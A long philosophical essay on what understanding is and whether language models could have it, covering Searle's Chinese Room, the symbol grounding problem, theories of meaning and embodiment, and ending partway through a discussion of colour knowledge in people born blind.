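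Woodward's test also shows that understanding differs from good prediction. The needle of a barometer drops before a storm. Someone who had recorded needles and storms for years could predict storms well, and could compress the record by using each to predict the other. But he could not learn from these records what would happen if he pushed the needle up by hand, because in all of them the needle moved with the air pressure. The storm would come anyway, since the pressure drives both. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon therefore treated statistical patterns as evidence of causes and not as explanations in themselves. Adding records from broken barometers would narrow the gap between prediction and understanding, because they would show storms arriving with the needle stuck on "fair".

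Philosophers disagree about whether the connections we grasp hold among our beliefs or among things in the world. On Carl Hempel's account, we explain the rusting of a metal bar by deriving a sentence about the rust from a general law and sentences about the moisture and the metal. Jaegwon Kim remarked that everything in such an explanation happens among our own beliefs. If understanding were only fitting beliefs together, a coherent conspiracy theory might provide it. Others say that we grasp real dependences in the world. John Greco adds that we may still grasp them through something in the mind, as a visitor learns the layout of Manhattan from a map. On this view, systematising information produces understanding only if the system matches how the things it describes depend on one another.

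### Compression and use

Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) stays closer to the idea of systematising information. As Wei (2026) summarises it in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, to understand something is to have a compact representation from which one can recover the facts one needs, rather than a long list of separate facts. A cautious householder may have memorised twenty rules, such as never running a heater from a thin extension lead and never putting a cable under a rug. An electrician needs to memorise few of them, because she knows that current heats a wire, that a thin wire heats more, and that a covered one cools more slowly. She can work out the twenty rules from that, and others that nobody has written down.

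A compressed file is compact too, but it doesn't understand its contents. Wilkenfeld's view requires both an internal structure and the ability to use it, so Chen and colleagues class it as a hybrid. Compression can also leave out too much. Wei considers a forest fire whose cause might be lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line. "One of these four" fits every possibility but doesn't identify which one explains this fire. In Wei's logic, an explanation that joins alternatives with "or" therefore ranks below each of them.

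The barometer is a harder case for Wilkenfeld, because a short rule linking needles to storms compresses the weather record without showing why storms come. A defender can reply that the facts to recover include what would happen if someone moved the needle. The rule gets these wrong, so it doesn't compress all the relevant information. But this reply relies heavily on Woodward's test.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

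A father and his son both know that faulty wiring burned down their house, but the son knows it only because his father told him. If only the father understands why the house burned down, then understanding is not simply knowledge of a cause. Pritchard draws this conclusion in *Knowledge and understanding* and adds that people can also understand something without having the relevant knowledge. He takes understanding to be a cognitive achievement, a success that people owe largely to their own ability, and the son needs little ability to believe his father.

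In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), the philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends the opposite view, that a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened. The boy seems to be a clear counterexample, but Sliwa replies that his father knows more. The father already knows that cables fray, that heaters can set fire to curtains and that some people burn down their houses for the insurance money. So when he hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out fraud, a heater and a cigarette, and may wonder whether a fuse or a cable was to blame. The boy may learn only that nobody did it on purpose, and may still imagine that the television exploded. On Sliwa's view, understanding comes in degrees because a person can know more or less about a thing.

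She also doubts that the boy could know the cause and understand nothing. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. Woodward's test gives her some support, because a boy who knows a little more than the words can answer at least one question about how things might have been. He can say that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound.

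Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that acid turned a strip of litmus paper red and still not understand why it did, because they don't see how acid has this effect. Grimm thinks that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People who chop onions understand why their eyes are watering, though few could describe the chemistry.

Wei's logic makes room for both judgements by giving understanding levels. At the lowest level, a person has an explanation. Ordinary understanding takes a second explanation, of why the first one explains. An earlier version of the logic expresses this as

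$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2\, \mathsf{K}_i\,(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi)),$$

which means that person $i$ knows, for some $t_1$ and $t_2$, that $t_2$ explains why $t_1$ is an explanation of $\varphi$. Here $\varphi$ is the burning of the house, $t_1$ is the faulty wiring, and $t_2$ might be that bare wires spark and set light to timber. The father has both explanations and the boy has only $t_1$. Higher levels stand for stricter standards. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom, but not in a university seminar.

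The examples of understanding without knowledge rely on luck. Suppose you drive through a district full of fake barns and happen to look at the only real one. Many philosophers deny that you know it is a barn, because you could easily have been wrong. Hills imagines a school where all but one of the history books are very inaccurate. By chance you get the accurate one, read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and conclude that he was evil. She thinks that you don't know why he was evil, because your belief was too lucky, but that you understand why, because you can draw this conclusion and others like it. Pritchard says the same of someone who asks a real fire officer what caused a fire, when an impostor could easily have answered instead.

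Sliwa replies that this kind of luck is common and leaves knowledge intact. A detective about to charge the wrong man notices a tiny clue because a spider walks across it. She was lucky to find the clue, but she now knows who the murderer is. Sliwa also argues that it sounds contradictory to say that the father understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why. Palmira (2019), in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, answers that a view which separates understanding from knowledge can account for the way we talk, and that Sliwa's view leads to an infinite regress. Experiments on whether people attribute understanding in cases of luck have had mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

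The boy's case matters more than the lucky ones for working out what understanding adds to information. If Sliwa is right, more information would close the gap between the boy and his father, as long as it included how wires, heat and timber affect one another. Hills can answer that a person might have all the information and still fail to put it together. A student may know each line of a proof by heart, and know that each follows from the one before, yet be unable to prove a similar theorem. Sliwa could say that such a student knows less than he seems to, though both philosophers would want to test him on the similar theorem.

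They also differ over whether one person can pass on understanding by telling another. Hills thinks this is difficult or impossible because understanding is an ability, and you can't give someone an ability by describing it. But if you arrive late and say "traffic", your friend at once understands why. The explanation works because your friend already knows about roads and rush hours, while the boy knows nothing comparable about wires.

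### Does understanding have to be true?

The father's explanation of the fire is true, but much of science is not strictly true. Physics teachers explain how a block slides down a slope by pretending that there is no friction. The block then accelerates at $g \sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the slope, whatever the block weighs. Starting from rest, it slides down a 2-metre slope at 30 degrees in 0.90 seconds. Every real slope has some friction. If understanding is *factive*, meaning that it can consist only of truths, it is puzzling that the frictionless slope helps us to understand real ones.

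Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, concludes that understanding is not factive, since requiring it to be would fit neither how people use the word nor how science works. She compares an idealised model to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which may differ slightly from the shade on the tin and still give the customer access to that shade. In *Models in Scientific Understanding* she limits which falsehoods are acceptable by requiring a connected network of commitments that rests on facts, responds to evidence and lets a person draw new conclusions. She thinks even an all-knowing God would do well to use idealised models to understand how fluids behave.

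Her opponents reply that idealisations do help, but not because of what is false in them. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that Elgin's own view is best read similarly, as saying that the falsehoods are useful instruments but don't provide understanding in themselves. Michael Strevens says that an idealisation indicates which factors make no difference. If the slope is icy, with a coefficient of friction of 0.02, the block takes 0.92 seconds to slide down, compared with 0.90 without friction. Setting friction to zero conveys the truth that friction hardly matters here. On a wooden slope with a coefficient of 0.5, the block takes about 2.5 seconds, and a person who still ignored friction would misunderstand the slide.

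Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, present the ideal gas law as the central case in this dispute. The law treats gas molecules as if they exerted no forces on each other at a distance. The two sides have less to disagree about in the case of the slope. Both can say that a physicist understands the slope if she ignores friction on ice and includes friction on wood. On Elgin's view, EQUATION's neglect of air resistance would not count against it. But EQUATION would apply the same formula to a feather and a hammer without indicating that the formula fits only one of them.

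### Does grasping need experience?

All these accounts treat grasping as something a person does with what they know. David Bourget argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017) that grasping requires conscious experience. Someone who sees no colours can believe, on good authority, that ripe tomatoes are red, but in one sense they don't grasp what they believe. Bourget thinks the more plausible explanation is that they lack the right experience, not that they can't draw enough conclusions from the belief. Even if such a person learned all of optics and sorted ripe tomatoes perfectly with a light meter, many of us would still feel that they were missing something.

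Chen and colleagues discuss an example that doesn't involve a missing sense. You may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth, and then see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, which shows the two to scale. Seeing them seems to deepen your understanding, or to give you a different kind that unconscious beings could not have. But it may also give you information that isn't obvious from the number. The 1.3 million compares volumes, and its cube root is about 109, so the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. A program can calculate this without seeing anything, so the example doesn't show that the experience itself deepens or changes your understanding.

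Experience may matter more when we try to understand a person. A psychologist could in principle map all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears, and how each depended on the others, and still not know what it was like to be him. Critics point out that someone can live through a series of events and be unable to explain them, so sharing Lincoln's point of view would not automatically explain what he did.

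The *feeling* of understanding differs from the experience Bourget has in mind, and it is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Hempel worried that bad explanations can be very satisfying, and conspiracy theorists often feel they understand a great deal. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, such as how a helicopter takes off or how pedalling moves a bicycle. The philosopher Henk de Regt concluded that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A machine's report that it understands, or its lack of any such feeling, would be at least as weak as evidence. Bourget can accept all this, since he doesn't claim that grasping a thing comes with a sense of having grasped it.

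### What a machine would have to do

Suppose a machine answers questions about why houses burn down. Accounts of understanding differ on what it would need in order to understand the subject.

| Account | What the machine would need |
|---|---|
| Hills | To follow and give explanations, and to predict and explain fires similar to those it has met but not the same |
| Woodward | To say correctly what would have happened if things had been different, including when a change would make no difference |
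| Wilkenfeld | A compact internal structure from which it can work out the facts it needs |
| Sliwa | To know why houses burn down, with better understanding the more it knows |
| Pritchard | To reach explanations largely through its own cognitive ability |
| Elgin | A connected network of commitments that rests on facts, responds to evidence and supports new conclusions, even if parts of it are false |
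| Bourget | Conscious experience of the right kind |

An examiner could test whether a machine meets Hills's and Woodward's requirements by asking it questions it had not been given before. Testing for Wilkenfeld's requirement would also involve examining the machine's internal workings, because a lookup table like Ned Block's could pass the exam. Pritchard's requirement would exclude a program whose engineers had written in each explanation by hand, but it is less clear what he should say about a program that learned its explanations from human-written text.

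Sliwa's account raises a further difficulty because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and they disagree about whether any AI system has beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such accounts to internal representations with similar content about causes and explanations. Elgin's definition has a related problem. It says that a person who understands a topic reflectively endorses the whole network, and it is not obvious what would count as endorsement in a machine. If Bourget is right, no answer about fires could show that a machine understands them, because a system without experience might give the same answers.

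## The argument that symbols alone carry no meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) also denied that good answers prove understanding, but he based his argument on how computers work. A computer handles symbols according to their shapes, and Searle argued that this can never make the symbols mean anything to the computer.

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could do the same because it had a representation of what people know about restaurants. Searle objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the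 story, but not to "weak AI", which uses such programs as tools for testing theories of the mind.

To test this claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which shapes to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and call what he hands back "answers". Eventually, someone who reads only the answers would find them as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the ones he gives in English to questions about English stories. But he understands the English answers and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about a hamburger.

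The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea to several earlier thought experiments. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

The encyclopedia sets out the core of Searle's argument roughly like this, where C is a program for conversing in Chinese:

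1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that anything that runs C comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run C without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 he gave a broader argument:

1. Programs are purely formal: they have only syntax, which means rules about the shapes of symbols.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
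4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Both arguments are valid, so a critic must reject a premise. The room is Searle's evidence for the third premise of the broader argument, so he would be arguing in a circle if he used that premise to prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

If Searle is right, intelligence can't simply be processing information. He thought this phrase was ambiguous. If processing information includes grasping what the information is about, computers don't do it. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, computers do it, but so do stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes. This is close to the difference between the semantic and the statistical senses of information. But Dretske thought a fuel gauge carries information about the tank whether or not anyone reads it, while Searle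 thought a computer's symbols are about things only for the people who program and use it.

### The systems reply

According to the most common reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any Chinese word meant. Some critics said a subsystem inside him would understand Chinese. Searle thought the subsystem wouldn't understand it either. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough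 for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

This answer relies on an invalid step from "I don't understand Chinese" to "nothing in me understands Chinese". Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one if asked. David Cole adds that the Chinese answers would not express Searle's own beliefs. The answers to "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" would not give Searle's height or his breakfast. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's, and that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against such a mind.

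The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that someone could create a disembodied understanding by carrying out a program without any effect on their own consciousness. But implausibility is weaker than the refutation Searle claimed. Searle's thought experiment leaves open the possibility that running a program creates understanding in something other than the person running it. His critics haven't shown that it does. Their main evidence is that the answers are good, but the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

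### The robot reply

One reply is that a computer controlling a robot with a camera, arms and legs could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does, by seeing and handling some. Searle first observed that this reply concedes a good deal to him, because if the computer needs causal links with the world, manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

He also denied that the links would help. Suppose he is in the robot's head, doing the computer's work. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to deal with.

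The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man following rules in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world, which doesn't show that there is no right kind. Searle's answer also depends on what the man knows, which may not be what the robot knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines the robot destroying much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows the program in his notebooks, unaware of the damage. Searle would not be guilty, because the robot's actions would not be his. If that is right, the robot's knowledge needn't be his either.

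Many philosophers now accept some version of the robot reply. They agree with Searle that a program alone isn't sufficient for understanding, but think it lacks only a link to the world, which a machine could have. They disagree about whether this link has to be a body that senses and acts.

### The brain-simulator reply

A third reply is based on a hypothetical program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If the speaker understands the story, it's hard to see why the computer running the program wouldn't.

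In response, Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. The man opens and closes valves according to his rules, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

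Searle thought understanding was possible without a human brain. Martians with a different chemistry might understand things, and so might an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours. But he insisted that anything that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and left it to science to find out what those powers are.

Searle's comparison with rain is open to question. A simulated rainstorm produces no water, but a program that simulates someone doing long division produces the right quotient. Searle could reply that the machine doesn't literally divide, and that people use it to divide. Even so, his critics can ask why understanding should be more like rain than like arithmetic.

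Another objection comes from Zenon Pylyshyn, who imagined replacing the cells of someone's brain, one after another, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would presumably go on talking as before. If Searle is right, their words would stop meaning anything to them, suddenly or gradually, though nobody else could notice.

Searle's case is weakest here. In the original room, he could appeal to what he himself would know, but with the pipes he relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argue that such intuitions are unreliable. A man who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light because he is waving it far too slowly, and this doesn't refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Searle's conclusion could still be true even if the intuition behind it is unreliable. His critics have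 no agreed explanation of how a pattern of processing produces understanding, and Searle hasn't explained how the brain produces it either.

### Block's table

Someone who does not accept Searle's claim about all programs can still doubt that good answers prove understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block made the weaker claim that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems might behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent.

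His example is the conversing machine that Legg and Hutter's definition would count as intelligent. Its programmers fill a table in advance with a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type at each point in a conversation of limited length. During the conversation, the machine looks up the exchange so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass Turing's test, but the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

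Such a table would be enormous. If an interrogator can choose from 1,000 sentences at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns, there are $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ possible conversations, while the Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms. Block's argument works even if nobody can build the table, because he was attacking the view that intelligence *consists* in behaving intelligently, or in being disposed to, and a coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

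The table lacks intelligence because of the way it works, so it doesn't count against every program. It stores its replies about a burning house and a burning barn separately, and works out neither. Another program could give the same replies by working out what follows from what, and nothing in Block's example suggests this program would lack intelligence. Searle's argument, by contrast, is meant to cover every program, because a man could follow any set of rules without understanding the symbols. Block was one of the first to press the systems reply, so he didn't think his own machine supported Searle's conclusion.

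Language models are not the kind of machine Block described. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner note that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They also warn that training a model to predict the next word doesn't mean it does nothing else. Natural selection shaped human beings to reproduce, but reproduction isn't all we do. To find out how a model predicts, researchers have to study the trained model itself.

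### The dictionary and the octopus

Even a program that works things out might not understand what its words stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word you look up leads only to more Chinese words, so you could go on for ever without connecting any of them to the things they stand for. *Grounding* is whatever provides that connection. Harnad thought that the senses ground some words and that we can learn others from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by reading that it looks like a horse with stripes.

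A language model that has learnt only from text seems able to relate words only to other words, as a dictionary does. Its training text includes far more than a dictionary, such as news reports, novels, repair manuals and arguments. But the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that more text doesn't help. They distinguish the *form* of language, its marks or sounds, from its *meaning*, which relates the form to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They hold that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

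They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands and knows no English, listens in. It is very good at detecting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Small talk goes well. When the woman at the other end announces that she has invented a coconut catapult, the octopus can congratulate her, because people tend to reply to such news that way. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never had a way to connect "bear" with bears or "stick" with sticks.

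Searle assumes that the room's answers are flawless and denies that this shows understanding. Bender and Koller expect the lack of meaning to affect the answers, so their claim is easier to test. A current chatbot would give sensible advice about the bear, which seems to count against them. A good reply is that the octopus has overheard only two people, while the chatbot's training data includes plenty of advice about bears from people who understood the subject. The chatbot may be passing on their understanding, much as the boy in Pritchard's example passes on his father's explanation of the fire. But this reply also weakens the story, since the octopus may then fail because it has too little text, rather than because it has only text.

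Defenders of language models answer the grounding problem in three main ways, each based on a different theory of what gives words their meaning.

### Meaning from other words

*Conceptual role semantics* is the theory that a word or concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of others. Someone who grasps "bachelor" can infer "unmarried" from it, and someone who grasps "kiwi" connects it with "bird" and "flightless". In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this theory to language models. They pointed out that reference, the link between a word and a thing, can't be all there is to meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful though no such machine exists, and nobody can point to justice. People understand these terms through their relations to others, such as "energy", "friction", "fairness" and "punishment". People use these relations whenever they write, so text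 contains a great deal of evidence about them, and a model could learn them without seeing anything.

Suppose a model learns that a *blick* is heavier than a *dax*, and that a dax is heavier than a *wug*. It can infer that a blick is heavier than a wug, but the words might stand for three planets or three kinds of cheese. The relations don't determine what the words are about, so they don't determine whether "This is a dax" is true. Someone who thinks such relations are enough for meaning can reply that a whole language contains vastly more of them, and that few ways of matching its words to the world would fit them all. But having few possible matches doesn't by itself make the words about the world.

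According to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Ned Block, who developed a version of conceptual role theory, wondered whether conceptual role is the content of a concept or only helps to determine it. His version also included the links from the senses to concepts and from concepts to action, which a language model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Another problem is holism. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, then any change in the network could change every meaning in it, and two people with slightly different beliefs might never mean quite the same thing.

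The most serious doubt is whether next-word prediction teaches a model the right kind of relation. Knowing that "thunder" often appears near "lightning" is different from knowing what follows from the claim that there was thunder. Unlike an inference, a statistical association can't be right or wrong, only strong or weak. Piantadosi and Hill therefore have to show that the patterns a model learns function as inferences and don't merely resemble them.

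### Borrowed reference

The second answer is that words need a link to things, but each speaker does not have to establish it. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory on which a name refers to a person because of a historical chain that leads from today's speakers back to the occasion when someone first gave the person that name. Speakers need to know very little about the person. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is mistaken, but still refers to Einstein when using the name.

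Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. The people who wrote the training text used "Einstein" to refer to Einstein. If a model counts as part of their linguistic community, the name also refers to him when the model produces it, even if the model has never met a physicist or seen a photograph. Bender and Koller would then be wrong to think that a model's words need their own direct connection to the world.

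One objection is that a language model may be unable to intend anything. Kripke required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your cat, you are no longer using it for the emperor. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement, because children and people who speak involuntarily can refer to things without that intention.

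New names are harder to explain. A model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent names for the picture's parts. Nobody has used the names that way before, so the model has no reference to inherit. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald generally regard language models as a cultural technology that passes on the meaning of human text, but they think a model might have intentions in this case. In their view, we can say that a model has beliefs and intentions if that is the most manageable way to explain what it does. Pepp suggests that the model may need only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind.

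Inherited reference is a good reason to reject the claim that a model's sentences are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. A photocopy of a letter about Napoleon is also about Napoleon, though the photocopier understands nothing. Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's words have the meaning the community gives them, but that the model lacks the original intentionality that conscious understanding requires. Searle could agree with nearly all of this, since he never denied that people outside the room could read the Chinese answers and learn from them.

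### A function of tracking the world

The third answer is that meaning may be found inside the model. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. They draw on a common account of representation, in which an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information.

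These two conditions are not sufficient, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies normally activate a certain state in a frog's nervous system, but bees occasionally do too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. If the state has the function of detecting flies, we can call its activation by a bee a mistake. It has this function because earlier frogs that detected flies ate better and had more offspring.

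Training can act like natural selection, because it preserves internal states that help a model do well. But doing well at predicting text has little to do with truth. If many writers wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, a model does well by predicting "Sydney" wherever they would have written it. Mollo and Millière therefore turn to later training, in which people rank a model's answers. The raters prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so this training favours internal states that lead to true answers. Those states then have the function of tracking facts about the world, not just facts about text.

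On this view, a model needs the right history of learning to represent the world. It doesn't need a camera or a body, and having one would not be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later held the related view that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. On his account, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of you, the copy would have no beliefs, because it would have no history. This requirement excludes most machines but seems to allow for those that learn.

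The weak point is the raters, who may prefer a convincing but false answer when they can't check it. Training would then favour states that track what raters find convincing. Mollo and Millière could reply that the same doubt applies to the frog, since a state that responds to any small dark moving thing would have fed it just as well. But that reply extends the doubt to the whole approach without removing it. Whether current models contain such states is a separate question, which *The Philosophy of Language Models*, co-written by Millière, treats as controversial.

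Philosophers are therefore still divided, and according to the survey, much of the division comes from theories of meaning they held before language models existed. Those who think reference passes along historical chains will look at where a model's words came from, while those who think representation depends on function will look at its training and internal states. Kripke's followers may need no experiment to decide whether a model's "Einstein" refers to Einstein, but Mollo and Millière need evidence about particular models.

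### Which premise each side must defend

Searle's third premise, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, divides his critics. Piantadosi and Hill have to reject it, or at least show that a rich enough network of relations among symbols is already semantic. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept it, as can Mollo and Millière, because they think a trained model has more than syntax. They dispute the step from programs to the machines that run them. David Chalmers parodies this step by arguing that recipes are purely syntactic, that syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness and that cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. A program does nothing until it is run, but a running model is a physical system whose states have causes, effects and a history.

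Searle therefore has to defend a stronger claim than his third premise. He must show that no causal connection or training history that a computer could have would give its states a meaning of their own. The Chinese Room doesn't show this, because we can't infer from the man's ignorance what the right connections might do. In his later work, Searle used his view of computers to dismiss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligent machines. He also tied meaning to consciousness, but his argument then depends on the claim that understanding requires consciousness, which many of his critics reject.

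Bender and Koller need only a weaker premise, that learning from text alone never connects words to what speakers use them to communicate. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the text itself supplies enough of a connection for words to refer. If Mollo and Millière are right that the missing connection comes from human raters' judgements, Bender and Koller could be correct about the octopus and about models trained only to predict text, but their argument would still not apply to the chatbots that people use.

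## The argument that a mind needs a body

Mollo and Millière think training could give a machine's internal states meaning without a camera or a body. Some philosophers and roboticists tie intelligence to the body, as does the Catholic Church on different grounds. But "a mind needs a body" can mean at least three things, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **Concepts.** She knows what "slippery" means because she has felt her foot shoot out from under her. On this claim, our concepts come from sensing and moving.
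- **Relevance.** She sees at a glance that the shine on the top step matters and the colour of the door doesn't, and she shortens her stride without thinking about it. On this claim, a body gives a system the skill to see what matters in a situation.
- **Stakes.** The ice matters to her because she could break her neck. A weather station that records the same frost has nothing to lose. On this claim, only a living thing that can perish has anything at stake, and nothing can mean anything to a system without stakes.

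A robot that learned about ice by falling over might have the concept and the skill, and still have nothing at stake.

### Concepts from sensing and moving

The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave the claim about concepts its best-known form in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). On their *enactive* view, an animal and the world it perceives take shape together through what the animal does. They rejected the idea that a mind builds an inner copy of a world that is already there. Their main example was colour. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on petals that look plain to us, so the colours of a meadow depend partly on the animal looking. But bees don't invent the colours, since flowers and insects evolved together.

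The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view by building robots. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes how he made them from simple layers, each linking sensors to motors. One layer steered the robot away from nearby obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer kept a central map, because the robot could always look again, and Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move about competently and very little time after that to produce language and science. He inferred that language and expert knowledge would be fairly simple to add once a machine could perceive and act.

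Engineers have since reversed Brooks's order of construction. Language models could discuss plumbing fluently at a time when robots struggled to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. This counts against his order, but the models may have gained some of what the skipped layers provide from the language of people who have bodies. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which a model can pick up from text.

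Varela, Thompson and Rosch supported their view with an experiment on kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a gondola at the far end of a beam, which carried it through the same movements as its partner. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Eight of the ten pairs had lived in darkness until one kitten was strong enough to pull the other, at 8 to 12 weeks old, and then spent three hours a day in the drum.

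The kittens that had walked learned to stretch out their paws as someone lowered them towards a surface, and they blinked at approaching objects. Their passive partners did neither. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a ledge between a shallow drop and a deep one, with glass over both. The active kittens always climbed down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose the deep side about as often as the shallow side.

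*The Embodied Mind* overstates the result when it describes the passive kittens as behaving as if they were blind. Their pupils reacted to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and after two days of running about in a lit room they passed the tests too. Later work by Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that attention explains part of the effect, because kittens that couldn't walk about but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the deep side. The experiment is good evidence that moving itself helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight. Since nobody tested what the kittens knew, it is weak evidence about concepts, and it gives no reason to think that a creature that never walked couldn't learn what a cliff is.

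If we understand "open the drawer" partly by simulating the movement, understanding it should affect how we move. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak found that people judging whether such sentences made sense answered faster when answering required moving their hand in the direction the sentence described. Eighteen laboratories later jointly repeated the experiment, and none found a reliable effect.

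Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, describe the evidence on this question as far from settled, because some effects depend strongly on the task and others have failed to replicate. They propose that a specialised language system in the brain works out a shallow meaning. This system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. For a deeper understanding, it has to pass information to other regions, which deal with people's minds, physical objects, places, perception and movement. Someone who reads that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another may stop at the shallow meaning, or may wonder whether he scraped it off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. If this hypothesis is right, systems for sensing and moving contribute to understanding some sentences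 on some occasions, which is a much weaker claim than that all concepts come from them.

### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke told of a blind man who, after much study, announced that he understood what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that someone without sight could learn facts about colours but never really grasp the colours themselves. Psychologists can test this with people blind from birth, who learned everything they know about colour without seeing it.

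Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has run several studies of what blind people know about how things look. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they reasoned from the kind of animal instead, for instance that a bat is a mammal and so probably has a mammal's coat.

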